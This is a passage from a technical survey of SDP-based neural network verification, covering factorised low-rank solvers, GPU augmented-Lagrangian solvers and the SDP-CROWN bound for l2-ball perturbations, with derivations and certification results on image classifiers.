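On 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10 neurons and one output, the result matched the exact MILP optimum in 95% of cases, while the basic SDP often left a large gap. On wider and deeper random networks, the solver found the optimum of the doubly non-negative relaxation in 84% to 100% of queries, depending on the architecture. That relaxation was exact in all but two instances.

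The 95% figure should be interpreted carefully because the factorised problem with two columns is no longer a relaxation. Each row of Y is a vector in the plane, and non-negative products mean that no two of these vectors are more than 90 degrees apart. They therefore all fit into a quarter of the plane, and a rotation can make every coordinate non-negative without changing $YY^\top$. This makes $YY^\top$ completely positive and the formulation exact. The global minimum is then the true smallest margin, and any local minimum is equal to it or higher. A match with the MILP shows that the solver found the worst case, as a good attack would, but proving that no input has a lower margin requires a certificate.

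The certificate is also harder to find than for the basic SDP. Many non-negativity constraints are active at once, so the dual multipliers are not unique, and the solver may return a set that fails the eigenvalue test even though another set would pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the multipliers that maximise the smallest eigenvalue. This search is an SDP of the same order as the original relaxation, which they solve with an interior-point method.

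In their experiments, the search never certified a suboptimal solution. In 0.075% of queries, it timed out before confirming a bound that matched the MILP. They note that any dual variables that pass the test are sufficient, so a faster method could stop early, but they leave that to future work.

The scaling test used a different kind of network, with all weights equal to 1 and k hidden layers of k neurons. At k = 11, which gives 143 neurons including inputs and outputs, the interior-point solver ran out of memory on the full relaxation. The factorised solver still worked, and its running time grew much more slowly. But the input region was a single point, so running the network once would have answered the query. The comparison also covers only the search for Y. Producing a certificate with the current method would require solving another SDP as large as the one on which the interior-point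 solver ran out of memory.

### Low-rank solvers on GPUs

Specialised low-rank solvers avoid the large matrix factorisations that Knitro performs. They use an augmented Lagrangian method, which adds constraint terms weighted by multipliers and a quadratic penalty for violations to the objective, then improves the factor Y directly. *Accelerating Low-Rank Factorization-Based Semidefinite Programming Algorithms on GPU* (2024) introduced one such solver, cuLoRADS, and *cuHALLaR* (2025) presents another for GPUs. Lu and Yang report that cuLoRADS solved certain SDPs with a matrix of order 170 million within minutes on a GPU. That matrix would have about 3 × 10¹⁶ entries, but a factor with 10 columns needs only 14 gigabytes.

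There seem to be no published tests of these solvers on neural networks, so it is unclear whether they would perform as well there. Their speed on other SDPs is weak evidence, because the required rank and constraint structure can be very different. Majumdar and colleagues recommend augmented Lagrangian methods when an application can tolerate small constraint violations. A proof does not allow such violations, so a verifier would have to correct the final dual variables using an eigenvalue bound. At 10,000 neurons or more, computing that eigenvalue exactly could become the slowest part of the run.

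### SDP-CROWN: one extra parameter per layer

*SDP-CROWN* avoids large matrices entirely. It keeps the backward pass of bound propagation and changes only the constant term at each layer.

The method is for inputs in an ℓ2 ball. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the ball in a box before relaxing the ReLUs, so the relaxation also covers the corners of the box, which lie outside the ball.

Suppose the pre-activations y of a layer lie within a distance ρ of a centre $\hat y$. The backward pass needs a linear function $g^\top y + h$ that stays below $c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ throughout this ball, where c contains the coefficients of the layer's outputs. For any τ > 0, the term $\tfrac{\tau}{2}(\|y - \hat y\|^2 - \rho^2)$ is zero or negative inside the ball, so adding it gives

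$$c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(y) - g^\top y \;\ge\; \sum_i\Big[c_i\max(0, y_i) - g_iy_i + \tfrac{\tau}{2}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2\Big] - \tfrac{\tau}{2}\rho^2.$$

The neurons are now separate. For each one, the expression in brackets is one parabola where $y_i$ is positive and another where it is negative. Taking the lower of the two minima and adding up the neurons gives

$$h = -\tfrac12\Big(\tau\big(\rho^2 - \|\hat y\|^2\big) + \tfrac1\tau\|\varphi\|^2\Big), \qquad \varphi_i = \min\{c_i - g_i - \tau\hat y_i,\; g_i + \tau\hat y_i,\; 0\}.$$

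The paper derives the same formula from the dual of an SDP with one 3 × 3 matrix per neuron. The only new parameter is τ, the multiplier on the ball constraint. Every positive τ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can optimise τ by gradient ascent together with the slopes of α-CROWN. The experiments used 300 steps. Computing h takes time proportional to the layer's width, which is much less than the time needed to multiply by the layer's weights.

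### Where the square root comes from

If the ball is centred at zero, the best τ gives $h = -\rho\|\varphi\|_2$. With the same slopes, bound propagation gives $-\rho\|\varphi\|_1$. For a layer of width $w$, $\|\varphi\|_1$ is at most $\sqrt{w}$ times $\|\varphi\|_2$, and it reaches that factor if all the entries of $\varphi$ are equal.

In one example, the pre-activations of 100 neurons lie in the unit ball around zero, and the objective is to minimise the negative sum of the neurons' outputs. Bound propagation and SDP-CROWN both use a linear lower bound with a slope of −1/2 for each neuron. The constant term is −50 for bound propagation and −5 for SDP-CROWN. The linear part adds another −5, so the final bounds are −55 for bound propagation and −10 for SDP-CROWN, which equals the true minimum.

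The proof of the factor √w covers only one layer and a ball centred at zero. For other centres and deeper networks, the evidence is experimental. In the paper's worked example, a deeper network computes $-|x_1 - x_2|$ on a disc of radius 1 around the point (1, 1). Bound propagation gives a lower bound of −2, and SDP-CROWN gives −√2, the exact minimum.

Each deeper layer needs its own ball. A simple choice is to centre the ball on the values the network computes for the reference input, and to multiply the radius by the largest singular value of each weight matrix along the way. The paper's formula for the centre omits the ReLUs, so in general the resulting ball need not contain the real pre-activations. If each of six layers has a largest singular value of 3, the radius grows by a factor of 729. The method therefore works best on networks whose weight matrices have small singular values.

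### Results and limits of SDP-CROWN

The table shows the share of 200 images that each method certified and the average time per image. GCP-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that adds cutting planes, had a time limit of 300 seconds. The last column gives results for a method that uses only the product of the layers' largest singular values, which bounds how fast the output can change. The times in that column are for computing the bound once.

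| Network | n | Attack | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Singular values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two layers of 100 | 984 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 41% (173 s) | 29% (0.02 s) |
| Digits, ConvSmall | 5,588 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 0% (17 s) | 19.5% (248 s) | 77.5% (0.1 s) |
| Photographs, CNN-B | 15,866 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 0% (8.7 s) | 3% (290 s) | 33% (0.3 s) |
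| Photographs, ConvLarge | 65,536 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% (47 s) | 6% (286 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) |

On the largest network, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of the images, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN, and took about 50% more time. No interior-point solver could solve the full SDP at this size.

These results depend heavily on how the networks were trained. Every model was retrained to keep its singular values small, so that robustness to ℓ2 perturbations would be provable at all. This reduced accuracy somewhat. The digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons classified 79% of images correctly, compared with 96.8% for the adversarially trained network of the same size in the 2020 experiments. The retraining also explains why a simple product of singular values beats α-CROWN on all four networks. SDP-CROWN improves on that product by 3.5 to 16.5 percentage points, which is a fairer measure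 of what the semidefinite argument adds than its margin over α-CROWN.

According to its abstract, SDP-CROWN approaches the tightness of computationally intensive SDP methods, but the experiments compare it with such a method on only one network. On that network, the low-rank SDP certified 53% of inputs, GCP-CROWN 41% and SDP-CROWN 32.5%. The low-rank SDP took more than 400 times as long as SDP-CROWN.

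The advantage is also specific to ℓ2 perturbations. If the input region is a box, the verifier would first have to enclose it in a ball, and for a digit image with 784 pixels, the smallest ball has radius 28ε. The paper describes an extension that intersects an ellipsoid with the box of pre-activation bounds, but all its experiments use ℓ2 balls. For most of the networks in earlier sections, the perturbations are box-shaped, so these results don't show that SDP-CROWN would help there.
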